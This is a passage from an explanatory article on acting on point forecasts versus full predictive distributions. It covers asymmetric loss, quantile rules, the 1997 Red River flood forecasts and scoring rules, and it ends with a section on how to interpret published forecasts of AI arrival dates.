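| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 43.2% | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 50.0% | 99.995% |

The correct figure cannot exceed 50 percent, because the engineer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the machine is perfectly safe. Using the mean rate ignores that possibility and treats each use as an independent trial with a known risk.

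The expected number of disasters in a million uses is 1 by either method, because it is linear in the rate. But inserting the mean rate overstates the chance of at least one disaster and understates the chance of several. It gives an 8 percent chance of three or more, while averaging over the rates gives 16 percent.

If every disaster causes the same loss and the machine keeps running, the mean rate is enough for the decision. Suppose instead that the first disaster causes a loss of 100 units and destroys the machine, and that the owner receives 50 units for agreeing to a million uses, whether or not a disaster occurs. The expected loss from disaster is 43 units, so he should agree. If he calculated the expected loss from the mean rate alone, he would get 63 units and refuse.

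A single number is enough again if the forecaster forecasts the event on which the decision depends. "At least one disaster in a million uses" is a yes-or-no event, and its probability of 43 percent is enough for an owner who must accept or refuse all the uses together. An owner who can stop partway needs to know about the two rates, because a safe record is evidence about which one is true. After a million uses without a disaster, the probability that the higher rate is the true one falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

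### Small uncertainty

When the loss is smooth and the uncertainty is small, acting on the mean is nearly right even if the loss is neither linear nor quadratic. Economists call this first-order certainty equivalence, after the title of a 1969 paper by Edmond Malinvaud. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point using its derivatives at that point, shows why it holds.

Write the unknown quantity as y = m + e, where *m* is its mean and the deviation *e* has mean zero and variance *v*. With subscripts for derivatives, the loss is approximately

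L(a, m + e) ≈ L(a, m) + e × L_y(a, m) + ½e² × L_yy(a, m).

Averaging over *e* removes the middle term and leaves

J(a) ≈ L(a, m) + ½v × L_yy(a, m).

A decision maker who acts on the mean minimises L(a, m) and ignores the remaining term. That term shifts the best action by about −½v × L_ayy / L_aa, which is proportional to the variance v. The expected loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so the excess loss grows with the square of the shift. Halving the standard deviation therefore cuts the shift to a quarter and the excess loss to a sixteenth.

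The factory manager is an example if her cost is the cube of each month's output instead of the square. Her order will be 100 units plus or minus *d*, with equal chances. If she plans on the mean, she still makes 50 units now, but the best amount is 50 + *d*²/200.

| Possible orders | Best output now | Excess loss of making 50 | Excess loss as a share of the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
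| 90 or 110 | 50.5 | 75 | 0.03% |
| 80 or 120 | 52 | 1,200 | 0.4% |
| 60 or 140 | 58 | 19,200 | 4.1% |

Even with the widest gap between the orders, ignoring the uncertainty adds only about 4 percent to her expected cost.

Young (1975), in *Certainty Equivalence, First Order Certainty Equivalence, Stochastic Control, and the Covariance Structure*, changes the variances and covariances of the parameters in a one-period problem to examine how far the approximation departs from the exact result. Brainard's uncertain multiplier illustrates this kind of effect. With the same gap and mean multiplier as before but a standard deviation of 0.1, the best action is 9.9 and acting on the mean has an excess loss of only 0.01, compared with 5 at a standard deviation of 0.5.

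The approximation works only for a smooth loss. A loss of 1 unit per week of error has a kink at zero error, and its best action is the median. If the three possible delays of the supply ship all moved halfway towards 4.4 weeks, the gap between the mean and the median would halve, from 2.4 weeks to 1.2, rather than shrink to a quarter. The mean therefore becomes nearly right more slowly than it does for a smooth loss.

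### The same best action for every outcome

Sometimes even a poor point forecast is enough. Suppose that, on the coast where a shortage kills people, food comes only in one sealed crate that holds 25 weeks' supply. The leader should take it whether the ship will be 2, 4 or 20 weeks late. Any forecast within that range leads to the same action as the full distribution.

A standard way to check for this is to calculate what better information would be worth. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) describes the expected value of partial perfect information, which is the average improvement in the decision from learning one uncertain factor exactly. Felli and Hazen proposed it as a measure of sensitivity in the late 1990s, and most of its later development came from medical decision making. The value is zero if the best action is the same whatever the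 factor turns out to be. The fundraiser's organiser made this calculation for the probability of rain and got $0 in one case and $150 in the other.

A large uncertainty can therefore have no effect on a decision, and a small one can change it if the forecast is near a break-even point. But the decision maker has to know the range of possible outcomes to check whether the uncertainty matters. If the ship could be 30 weeks late, one crate would no longer be enough in every case, and the leader could not tell this from a point forecast of 4.4 weeks.

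### Measuring what a point forecast costs

Outside these cases, acting on a point forecast usually has some excess loss. Max Henrion named this quantity the *expected value of including uncertainty*.

Henrion, in *Catching a plane example and EVIU*, considers when to leave home for the airport. A traveller who uses median values for the drive, the walk from the car park and the time needed at the gate concludes that he needs exactly 80 minutes. In the model, leaving then gives him about a 50 percent chance of missing the plane. Once he allows for the uncertainty, the best time to leave is around 110 minutes before departure.

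The value of including uncertainty depends on which point forecast the decision maker would otherwise have used. For the expedition, with a loss of 1 unit per week of error, it is 0.72 units if the leader would have packed for the mean delay and zero if she would have packed for the median. The value of perfect information is a separate measure of what she would gain by learning the true delay before departure. Under quadratic loss, perfect information is worth 27.84 units to her, but including uncertainty is worth nothing if she already acts on the mean.

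When a decision has several stages, the comparison has to allow for later adjustments, as does a measure John Birge defined in 1982 for linear planning problems. The planner solves the problem with every unknown at its mean, takes only the first action from that plan, and then responds as well as possible to what happens. The *value of the stochastic solution* is her expected cost under this procedure minus the lowest expected cost.

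The same calculation applies to the factory manager who can make at most 60 units next month and whose order will be for 80 or 120. Suppose she can buy missing units from a competitor at 240 each. If she plans on the mean, she makes 50 units now. If the order is then for 120, she makes 60 more and buys 10. Her expected cost over both cases is 5,950. Making 60 units now lowers the expected cost to 5,600, so the value of the stochastic solution is 350.

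Both measures require the full distribution, and someone who has it can use it to choose the best action. So the measures are useful mainly for deciding whether to do a full analysis for the next decision of the same kind. A bound that holds for every distribution would be more helpful to someone who has only the mean.

The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* give such a bound, based on Hans Witsenhausen's 1969 work. When the loss is the distance between the action and the outcome, as measured by a norm, the expected loss from acting on the mean is at most three times the lowest possible expected loss.

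To prove this, let a₀ be the available action closest to the mean *m*, and let *a* be any other available action. For every outcome, the distance from a₀ to the outcome is at most the distance from a₀ to *m*, plus the distance from *m* to *a*, plus the distance from *a* to the outcome. The first of these three distances is no longer than the second, because a₀ is the closest action to *m*. The second is at most J(a), because the distance to an average never exceeds the average distance. The third has an average of J(a). The expected loss of a₀ is therefore at most 3J(a).

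An example from the notes shows that the factor can come close to three. The only actions are −1 and +1. The outcome is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01, so its mean is 0. Choosing −1 gives a loss of 0 in the common case and 100 in the rare one, for an expected loss of 1. Choosing +1 gives a loss of 2 in the common case and 98 in the rare one, for an expected loss of 2.96.

Both actions are equally far from the mean, and the notes assume that the decision maker picks the worse one. The example doesn't depend on this tie. If the rare outcome is 99.1, the mean moves to 0.001, the decision maker has to choose +1, and her expected loss is still nearly three times the lowest she could achieve.

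Packing 4.4 weeks for the expedition has an expected loss of 3.12, which is 1.3 times the 2.40 for the best amount and so below the bound. When the mean is an available action, as it is here, the first leg of the detour has zero length and the same argument gives a factor of two. But under a norm, a shortage and a surplus of the same size have the same loss, so these bounds don't cover decisions in which a shortage is worse.

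### When actions must satisfy a constraint

A shopkeeper with a fixed stock to divide between two stores cannot choose the best amount for each store separately. *Coherence is not enough* shows when the mean is still enough in such cases. The result covers *Bregman losses*, which have the form

L(a, y) = φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a),

where φ is a convex function, one that curves upwards. The loss is the gap at *y* between the curve and the line that touches it at *a*. Quadratic loss is the case φ(y) = y². When the decision maker averages over *y*, the mean is the only feature of the distribution that appears in any term containing *a*. It is therefore enough to rank every action, so a linear constraint such as a fixed total doesn't change the result.

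Some Bregman losses are asymmetric, so asymmetry alone doesn't make the mean insufficient. For example, with φ(y) = y ln y and an outcome of 4, the loss is 0.77 for an action of 2 and 0.38 for an action of 6.

The shopkeeper still has to know which loss she faces. Suppose mean demand is 40 at one store and 60 at the other, and she has 85 units to allocate. Under quadratic loss, the best allocation is 32.5 and 52.5, which splits the 15-unit shortfall equally between the stores. Under the lopsided loss above, it is 34 and 51, which splits the shortfall in proportion to mean demand.

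For other losses, *Coherence is not enough* proves that no formula based on the mean alone can always work. If two distributions have the same mean but different best actions, any such formula gives the same answer for both and is wrong for at least one. Even an ordinary inventory problem meets this condition. In the paper's example, a missing unit costs 9 at the first store and 1.5 at the second, and a surplus unit costs 1 at either.

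| Variance of demand (first store, second store) | Best allocation of 85 units |
|---|---|
| 400 and 100 | 51.1 and 33.9 |
| 44 and 900 | 45.9 and 39.1 |

Mean demand is 40 and 60 in both rows. If the shopkeeper acts on these means and chooses the allocation that suits quadratic loss, 32.5 and 52.5, the expected cost with the variances in the first row is 123. That is about 35 percent more than the 91 expected from the best allocation.

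### One forecast for many users

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that estimates whether a person has an infectious disease. The same estimate might be used to decide whether the person should go for a walk or work in a nursing home, where a mistake is far more serious.

A calibrated probability can inform both decisions. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives a 20 percent probability happen 20 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A user who knows only a calibrated forecast cannot do better than to treat it as the true probability and minimise his own expected loss.

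A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Suppose a disease affects 2 percent of the young and 18 percent of the old, and the two groups are equally large. A forecast of 10 percent for everyone is calibrated. If treating someone causes a loss of 15 units and prevents a loss of 100 in anyone who has the disease, a doctor with this forecast treats nobody, and the average loss is 10 units per person. With a separate forecast for each group, she treats only the old, and the average loss falls to 8.5 units.

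Gopalan and colleagues therefore propose a stronger standard, the *omnipredictor*. This is a model whose forecasts each user can convert into actions for his own loss, doing nearly as well as the best rule for that loss in a comparison class. The researchers show that a model meets this standard for a broad family of convex losses if it is *multicalibrated*, which roughly means calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. The guarantee is relative to the comparison class because learning every individual's true probability from data is impossible in general.

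Researchers have since studied how simple such a model can be. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, one weighted sum of a person's features, converted into a probability by a curve that never falls, can match the best linear rule for every loss in a large family. An earlier method combined many such models and needed more of them for greater accuracy. With K possible outcomes, a forecaster may need up to K − 1 weighted sums, which is also how many probabilities she has to state, since the last one follows from the rest. The theorem shows that the right weights exist, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to find them in general.

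A continuous quantity is harder to summarise in one number for many users. The mean suits quadratic loss and the median suits absolute error, but a user given only the mean or the median can't work out the other.

*Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) describes a retailer who sells an item for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price that changes daily. When the wholesale price is 30 cents, the best amount to stock is the 70 percent quantile of demand, and at 60 cents it is the 40 percent quantile. A forecast made before the price is known therefore has to include many quantiles.

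They also work out how many numbers a forecaster must give for users to estimate the expected loss of any action to within a small error ε. The outcome lies between 0 and 1, and the loss changes with the outcome at no more than a fixed rate. The first two rows of the table omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Losses the users may have | Numbers the forecaster must give | For ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
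| Any loss with a limited rate of change | about 1/ε | about 1,000 |
| Convex losses with a limited rate of change | about 1/ε^(2/3) | about 100 |
| Quadratic loss | the means of y and y² | 2 |

Under quadratic loss, the mean of y² affects only the size of the expected loss.

The simplest forecast for the first row divides the range into short intervals and gives the probability of each. For a ship that could be up to 20 weeks late, twenty weekly probabilities are enough. If a user's loss changes by at most 1 unit for each extra week of delay, he can treat every delay as falling in the middle of its week and choose an action whose expected loss is within 1 unit of the lowest possible.

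## Asymmetric loss: how far to move away from the mean

On the coast with no trading post, being a week short of food does the expedition far more harm than having a week's surplus. A loss function is *asymmetric* if an error in one direction causes a greater loss than an equal error in the other. The best action then usually lies to one side of the mean, at a distance that depends on both the loss function and the distribution.

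### The quantile rule

Let each week of missing food cost *u* and each surplus week cost *o*. The leader has *a* weeks of food on board and is wondering whether to add a little more. The extra food saves her *u* per week if the ship arrives later than *a*, and costs her *o* per week if it doesn't. Adding food is therefore worthwhile as long as

u × P(y > a) > o × P(y ≤ a).

The two sides balance when P(y ≤ a) = u / (u + o), so the best action is the u / (u + o) quantile. When u = o, this is the median, which is why 2 weeks was the best amount when each week of error added 1 unit of loss.

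If a missing week costs four times as much as a surplus one, the leader needs the 80 percent quantile, which is 4 weeks. At 19 to 1 she needs the 95 percent quantile, which is 20 weeks. With a surplus week costing 1 unit, the expected losses are:

| Weeks of food carried | Expected loss at 4 to 1 | Expected loss at 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6 | 45.6 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 31.6 |
| 4.4 (the mean) | 7.8 | 31.2 |
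| 20 | 15.6 | 15.6 |

At 4 to 1, packing for the mean adds almost nothing to her expected loss. Although shortages are worse, the best amount is slightly below the mean, because the rare 20-week delay raises the mean above the 80 percent quantile. At 19 to 1, packing for the mean doubles her expected loss.

The leader doesn't need to know exactly how bad starvation would be. She should carry 2 weeks of food if the ratio is below 1.5 to 1, 4 weeks if it is between 1.5 and 9, and 20 weeks if it is higher, whether it is 10 to 1 or 1,000 to 1. But she needs a good estimate of the chance of the long delay. At a ratio of 19 to 1, she should carry 20 weeks of food if that chance is 10 percent, but only 4 weeks if it is 4 percent.

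### Ordering stock

Economists call this the *newsvendor problem*, after a seller who buys newspapers in the morning and can't sell the leftovers the next day. If a paper costs him 40 cents and sells for $1, each missed sale costs him 60 cents of profit and each leftover costs him 40 cents, so he should stock the 60 percent quantile of demand. If the publisher buys back leftovers for 30 cents each, a leftover costs him only 10 cents, and he should stock the 86 percent quantile. If instead he pays 80 cents a paper and gets no refund, he should stock the 20 percent quantile and expect to run out on four days in five.

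A shop that restocks once a fortnight needs a quantile of its total sales over the fortnight, and it can't find this by adding up daily quantiles. Suppose daily demand is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the days are independent. The 95 percent quantile for one day is 13.3, and fourteen of these add up to 186. The 95 percent quantile of the total is only 152, because high and low days partly cancel. If demand varied between fortnights but was the same every day within one, 186 would be right. Daily means add up to the mean of the total in both cases, so a shop that plans on means doesn't need to know whether the days are related.

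Berry and West (2018), in *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, forecast sales for a supermarket chain that wants predictions for each of the next fourteen days, updated daily. Their data cover 179 items in one store over 2,192 days. They simulate many possible paths of sales for each item, so a manager can see the distribution of total sales or the chance that the total exceeds a given stock. They also add a random term to their model, because a forecast can be accurate about the general level of sales and still miss infrequent extremes. A manager who orders the 95 percent quantile needs the forecast to get those extremes right, while they hardly matter to one who orders the median.

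### When large shortages are disproportionately bad

The quantile rule assumes that the tenth missing week costs as much as the first. The *linex* loss, which Hal Varian introduced in 1974 in a paper on real estate assessment, drops this assumption. It is approximately linear in one direction and exponential in the other:

L(a, y) = exp(k(y − a)) − k(y − a) − 1.

When the asymmetry parameter *k* is positive, shortages are on the exponential side. With k = 1, the losses are:

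| Size of the error | Loss from a shortage | Loss from a surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 4 units | 49.6 | 3.0 |
| 8 units | 2,972 | 7.0 |

A shortage of 1 unit is about twice as bad as a surplus of 1 unit, but a shortage of 8 units is more than 400 times as bad as a surplus of 8.

Under a normal distribution this loss has a simple solution. Let the mean be *m* and the standard deviation σ, and write the action as m + c, where *c* is the correction. The expected loss is

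J = exp(k²σ²/2 − kc) + kc − 1.

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to *c* is zero when the exponent is zero, which gives c = kσ²/2, so the best action is the mean plus half the asymmetry parameter times the variance. As *k* approaches zero, the correction disappears and the loss becomes proportional to the squared error, so quadratic loss is a limiting case.

Under the quantile rule, by contrast, the correction for a normal distribution is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and at 19 to 1 that multiple is 1.645. For a mean of 10, the two losses compare as follows:

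| Loss function | Standard deviation | Best action | Expected loss of the best action | Expected loss of acting on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 1 | 2 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 16.0 |
| 19 to 1 | 4 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 31.9 |
| Linex, k = 1 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Linex, k = 1 | 4 | 18 | 8 | 2,980 |

Doubling the standard deviation doubles the correction under the 19-to-1 loss and quadruples it under linex. Linex requires a smaller correction than the 19-to-1 loss at the smaller standard deviation, but a larger one at the larger standard deviation. A decision maker who knows only that shortages are worse than surpluses therefore knows the direction of the correction but not its size.

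About half of the 2,980 comes from shortages of more than 16 units, which are four standard deviations above the mean and have a probability of roughly 1 in 32,000. Few forecasters have enough data to check whether a normal curve fits that far out, and the problem is worse when losses have no practical limit.

### Why the best forecast is biased

Suppose a forecaster works for one client, knows the client's losses and reports the best action as her forecast. If the client loses 19 times as much per unit of error when the forecast is too low as when it is too high, her forecasts will be too high 95 percent of the time. An auditor who checked only whether her errors averaged zero would conclude that she was incompetent.

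*Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) shows that the best forecast under asymmetric loss is biased and that the right amount of bias generally changes over time. The paper first assumes that the loss depends only on the error. If the predictive distribution is normal, the best forecast is then the mean plus a correction that depends only on the loss function and the current variance. For other distributions, the correction also depends on features such as skewness.

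To see what this means in practice, suppose the mean is always 10, the standard deviation is 2 in calm periods and 4 in unsettled ones, and half of all periods are calm. The client has a linex loss with k = 1 and can choose among three rules:

| Rule | Expected loss when calm | Expected loss when unsettled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act on the mean, 10 | 6.4 | 2,980 | 1,493 |
| Add a fixed 5, half the average variance | 4.0 | 24.1 | 14.1 |
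| Add half the current variance, 2 or 8 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The fixed correction removes most of the loss from acting on the mean, but its average loss is still nearly three times the minimum. Tuning the fixed amount lowers the average loss. The best amount is 7.3, which gives an average loss that is also 7.3.

A fixed correction can also be worse than none. If the standard deviation fell to 1 for a while, adding 5 would give an expected loss of 4.0, compared with 0.65 for acting on the mean. Christoffersen and Diebold prove that, under linex loss, a fixed correction is always worse than none when the variance is low enough.

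In an earlier version of the paper, Christoffersen and Diebold (1994) illustrate the result with a series whose past values don't help to predict its mean but do help to predict its variance, because large surprises tend to follow one another. A forecaster who reports means would give the same number every day, but a client with asymmetric losses should change his action as the variance changes.

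Most loss functions have no simple solution like the one for linex. For these, Christoffersen and Diebold propose simulating a very long series from the forecaster's model and searching for the formula, based on the current mean and variance, that gives the lowest average loss on that series.

### When a constant correction is enough

A point forecast is enough under asymmetric loss when the process is normal and the variance of its forecast error is constant. As Christoffersen and Diebold recount, Clive Granger proved in 1969 that the best forecast in this case is the mean plus a constant.

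The argument also works for errors that aren't normal, provided their shape and spread stay the same. Suppose the outcome is y = m + e, where the mean *m* changes from one occasion to the next but the distribution of *e* does not, and the action is a = m + c. If the loss depends only on the error y − a, which equals e − c, the expected loss doesn't depend on *m*, so the best *c* is the same every time. For example, if the errors are normal with a standard deviation that is always 2, a user who loses 19 times as much per unit when the action is too low as when it is too high adds 3.3 to every mean forecast and needs nothing else from the forecaster.

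She can estimate the correction herself by listing how far each past outcome exceeded its forecast and taking the 95 percent quantile of the list. This requires a long record. With only twelve past forecasts, the next error will exceed all the earlier ones about one time in thirteen, so even a correction as large as the biggest error on her list would be enough only about 92 percent of the time.

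Both assumptions can fail. The spread may be larger on the occasions that matter most. The loss may also depend on more than the error. For example, being a week short of food may be worse in midwinter, when long delays are more likely.

### The Red River flood of 1997

Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, face each other across the Red River. In late February 1997, the US National Weather Service issued an outlook that put the spring flood crest at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49.0 feet with normal precipitation, just above the 1979 record of 48.8 feet. In March, the Army Corps of Engineers recommended dikes 52 feet high, which allowed a margin of 3 feet over the higher figure.

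According to the National Weather Service's timeline, a blizzard on April 5 and 6 brought one to three inches of precipitation. The service kept citing a river level of 49 feet until April 14, when it forecast 50. It did not forecast 54 until the evening of April 18. Levees failed at river levels between 51.6 and 53.0 feet.

The river crested at 54.35 feet, 5.35 feet above the outlook. The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* of its survey after the flood estimates the damage around the two towns at $3.6 billion. No deaths were directly attributable to the flooding.

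The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, another part of the survey, describes the higher outlook value as roughly a median, so it was never meant as an upper limit. The river equalled or exceeded that value in 6 of 12 outlooks from 1980 to 1997, counting the 1997 outlook. A median suits someone who loses as much from a foot too much levee as from a foot too little, but a town behind a levee loses far more from a foot too little.

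*Who decides?* (Pielke, 1999) examines forecasts and responsibilities in the flood. *El Niño Policy Issues*, a page of the online textbook *Oceanography in the 21st Century*, summarizes Pielke's analysis and puts the outlook's uncertainty at about 10 percent, based on earlier flood predictions. Ten percent of 49 feet is 4.9 feet, more than the 3-foot margin of the recommended dikes.

A rough calculation, assuming that possible crests were normally distributed around 49 feet, estimates the value of higher dikes. If 4.9 feet was one standard deviation, the chance of a crest above the 52-foot dikes was 27 percent. If it was two, the chance was 11 percent. Raising the dikes to 55 feet would have cut these chances to 11 percent and 0.7 percent, respectively. If any crest above the dikes causes $3.6 billion of damage, the extra 3 feet would have been worth about $580 million in the first case and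 $370 million in the second. For comparison, the Corps used the February outlook to obtain $8 million for early flood-fighting. The calculation does not account for whether builders could have raised the dikes that far in time, or whether taller emergency dikes would have held.

Officials could not easily have made this calculation, because the outlook gave no figure for its uncertainty. Pielke found in interviews that some of them took 47.5 and 49 feet as the lowest and highest possible crests, and others took 49 feet as exact. Those who allowed for some uncertainty put it at anything from 1 to 6 feet. The survey team also found that the outlook had made people complacent, since the town had survived a flood only 0.2 feet lower in 1979. As the forecasts rose by half a foot to a foot at a time, flood fighters kept planning to add "just one more foot" to the levees, until it was too late to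 use their resources elsewhere.

Adding a constant based on past errors would have helped, but the spread of possible errors was probably larger in 1997 than in an ordinary year. Forecasters use a curve based on past measurements to convert a river's flow into a height. A record flood goes beyond those measurements, so forecasters have to extend the curve (National Weather Service, *Forecasting Methodology*). Ice, bridges and the very flat riverbed made the relation between flow and height unusually variable at Grand Forks. The survey attributes most of the error in the later crest forecasts to this relation.

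The service already had a method for calculating probabilities, and used it that spring for the Des Moines basin but not for the Red River. By 2009 its Red River outlooks included probabilities. MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reports an outlook with a 50 percent chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo. Readers can see from this that 38.6 feet is a median, but someone deciding how high to build a levee there would still need the river levels that have a 10 percent or 1 percent chance of being reached.

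### Do people decide better with probabilities?

Publishing probabilities improves decisions only if people can use them. Joslyn and LeClerc tested this with an experimental game in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details.

Each player managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter nights, the player could spend $1,000 on salt or do nothing and pay a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. The best rule is to salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least one in six, or about 17 percent. Players started with a virtual budget and received a small amount of real money if they managed it well.

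The first experiment had 304 participants, mostly young students, and LeClerc analysed data from 284. Every player saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw only this forecast, a second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw that chance as a number of days out of 100. A fourth group received advice on whether to salt, based on the 17 percent rule. The forecasts' average error was 3.3°F in one half of the game and 6.5°F in the other.

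For the 150 players who saw the more accurate forecasts first, LeClerc compared the expected cost of each player's choices with that of the best rule:

| Information shown with the temperature | Average excess loss per night |
|---|---|
| None | $330 |
| Advice only | $293 |
| Chance of freezing as a percentage | $223 |
| Chance of freezing as days out of 100 | $205 |

Both groups with probabilities did significantly better than the group with only a temperature. The advice made no significant difference.

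The probabilities also helped players adjust to a larger spread. LeClerc compared nights on which salting was the right choice in both halves of the game. When the forecast error doubled, players with probabilities salted more of these nights, up from 64 to 72 percent, while players without them salted fewer, down from 63 to 58 percent. Players who saw only temperatures added a safety margin, and the most common rule they described was to salt at forecasts of 34°F or below, two degrees above freezing. But they had no direct way to tell how large the margin should be, and they reduced it when the forecasts became less reliable and they needed a larger one.

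However, the type of information made no significant difference among players who saw the less accurate forecasts first. Even the players who benefited from probabilities used them poorly. On nights with the more accurate forecasts, their expected cost averaged about $1,015, while salting every night would have cost $1,000. Only 2 of the 155 players with probabilities described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Players who reported a probability threshold for salting put it at an average of 31 percent if they saw percentages and 27 percent if they saw days out of 100, well above the correct 17 percent. When the chance of freezing was between 17 and 23 percent, players who saw percentages wrongly withheld salt 65 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for players who saw only temperatures.

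In a second experiment, explaining the reasoning behind the advice neither lowered the average expected cost nor increased trust in the forecasts. In a third, players who saw both the advice and probabilities had an expected cost of $1,034 or $1,054 per night, depending on how the probability was expressed, compared with $1,121 for players who saw only a temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination is valuable, but no group in the third experiment saw probabilities without advice, so it can't show how much the advice added.

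### Should the forecaster make the correction?

One might object that a forecaster should never report a deliberately biased number. Users have different losses, and a correction that suits one harms another. For the forecast with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a user who loses 19 times as much from each unit of shortage as from each unit of surplus should act on 13.3. If a second user has the reverse losses and mistakes 13.3 for the mean, he subtracts his own correction of 3.3 and acts on 10. His expected loss is then 16, compared with 4.1 if he had acted on 6.7.

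Hidden corrections can also be added twice. If the forecaster reports 13.3 without disclosing the correction and the first user adds her own 3.3, she acts on 16.6 and her expected loss rises from 4.1 to 6.6. Something like this could have happened on the Red River. On April 3, two days before the blizzard, the river model's predicted crest was well below 49 feet, but the forecasters were reluctant to lower their figure. People who read "49 feet" that day could not have known that it already included some caution.

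Pielke argues that decisions about fighting floods belong at the local level, and that the National Weather Service should not determine how much risk a community faces. A forecaster who adds 5 feet to the forecast to protect a town makes part of the town's decision without knowing what else the town could do with the money it would spend on extra protection. Morss and Wahl (2007), in *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction and decision making*, include responsibility for how people use a forecast among the ethical issues that the Grand Forks case raises.

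These are good reasons not to publish a biased number as if it were the mean, but they don't justify publishing the mean alone. To make the correction herself, a user needs to know the spread and, under most loss functions, the shape of the distribution. A median published alone isn't neutral either, because anyone who acts on it directly treats shortages and surpluses as equally bad. Pielke, who wants communities to make the decision, also wants the weather service to better understand and communicate the uncertainty in its forecasts.

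A neutral report therefore gives the predictive distribution, or enough of its quantiles to serve users with different costs. This won't please everyone. In the survey of Red River users, some wanted a full set of probabilities, others wanted a single best estimate, and some wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value. The US National Academies advise forecasters to learn how people use their forecasts before deciding how to present the uncertainty.

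A forecaster can still offer a recommendation if she keeps it separate from the forecast and states the losses it assumes. For example, she could write, "The median crest is 49 feet. For a town that loses 19 times as much from each foot the levee is too low as from each foot it is too high, we recommend building to the 95 percent quantile." A town with different losses could then choose another quantile. If she has room for only one number, she should at least say which summary of the distribution it is.

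## Mean, median, mode or quantile: reading published forecasts of AI arrival dates

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability are usually quoted as a single year. That year may be the forecaster's median, her mode, or a date by which she sees only a 10 percent chance of arrival. Readers need to know which it is before they can judge the forecast or act on it.

### What each scoring rule rewards

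A *scoring rule* is a loss function used to grade forecasts. Gneiting wants anyone requesting a point forecast to name either the summary or the loss function. He calls a scoring rule *consistent* for a summary if reporting that summary minimizes the expected penalty, whatever the forecaster's predictive distribution. Anyone who chooses a scoring rule therefore also chooses a summary, perhaps without noticing.

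In three surveys of organisations that Gneiting cites, 44 to 52 percent of respondents used the absolute percentage error, which divides the size of the error by the outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or in 10. Her expected percentage error is 40 percent if she says 2 years and 200 percent if she says 10. If the error were measured in years instead, the two answers would be equally good.

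Some summaries have no consistent scoring rule. Gneiting proves this for conditional value-at-risk, a popular risk measure in finance that averages the outcomes beyond a chosen quantile. He left the mode as an open question. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) proves that no scoring rule reliably rewards the mode of a continuous quantity, even if every distribution has a single peak. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) notes that when the outcome comes in separate units, such as calendar years, a penalty of 0 for naming the right unit and 1 for any other does reward the mode.

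A forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, shows how far the summaries can differ. It dates the arrival of AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay of March 2026. The best date to report depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Summary it rewards | Date in Kokotajlo's forecast |
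|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong calendar year | Mode | 2028 |
| Error in years | Median | 2030 |
| Error in years, nine times as bad if the forecast is too late | 10 percent quantile | 2027 |
| Error in years, nine times as bad if the forecast is too early | 90 percent quantile | After 2050 |
| Squared error | Mean | 2032 at the earliest |

The last date is a lower bound, calculated from probabilities Ord gives for different periods. Kokotajlo's forecast has no finite mean if he allows any chance that such AI never arrives, so the mean is a poor summary of arrival dates.

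The mode of a forecast depends on the unit of time. Kokotajlo's most probable year is 2028, which falls in the current US presidential term, ending in January 2029. But his most probable term is the next one, at 35 percent, compared with 28 percent for the current term.

### When the forecaster doesn't name the summary

Often nobody tells a forecaster which summary to report. The economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, quoted by Gneiting, observe that some forecasters may then report means and others medians, modes or quantiles.

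Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, show how to infer from a forecaster's record which summary of her predictive distribution she reports. In the simplest case, if outcomes fall at or below her forecasts 70 percent of the time, she has in effect been reporting the 70 percent quantile. Their method also lets this percentage change with circumstances. They applied it to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth and to a European weather model's forecasts of rain in London, and found signs that both sets of forecasts overstated the extremes they predicted. Even with a long record, the method can't recover the forecaster's loss function, because many loss functions lead to the same summary, and it can't tell a mean from a median if the predictive distributions are symmetric.

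Human-level AI can arrive only once, so readers have no track record to check and must rely on the forecaster's wording, which is often ambiguous. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said a similar level of ability would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly no later than 2030. The first statement sounds like a mode or a median. The second gives a high quantile, 2030, and an earlier date without a probability.

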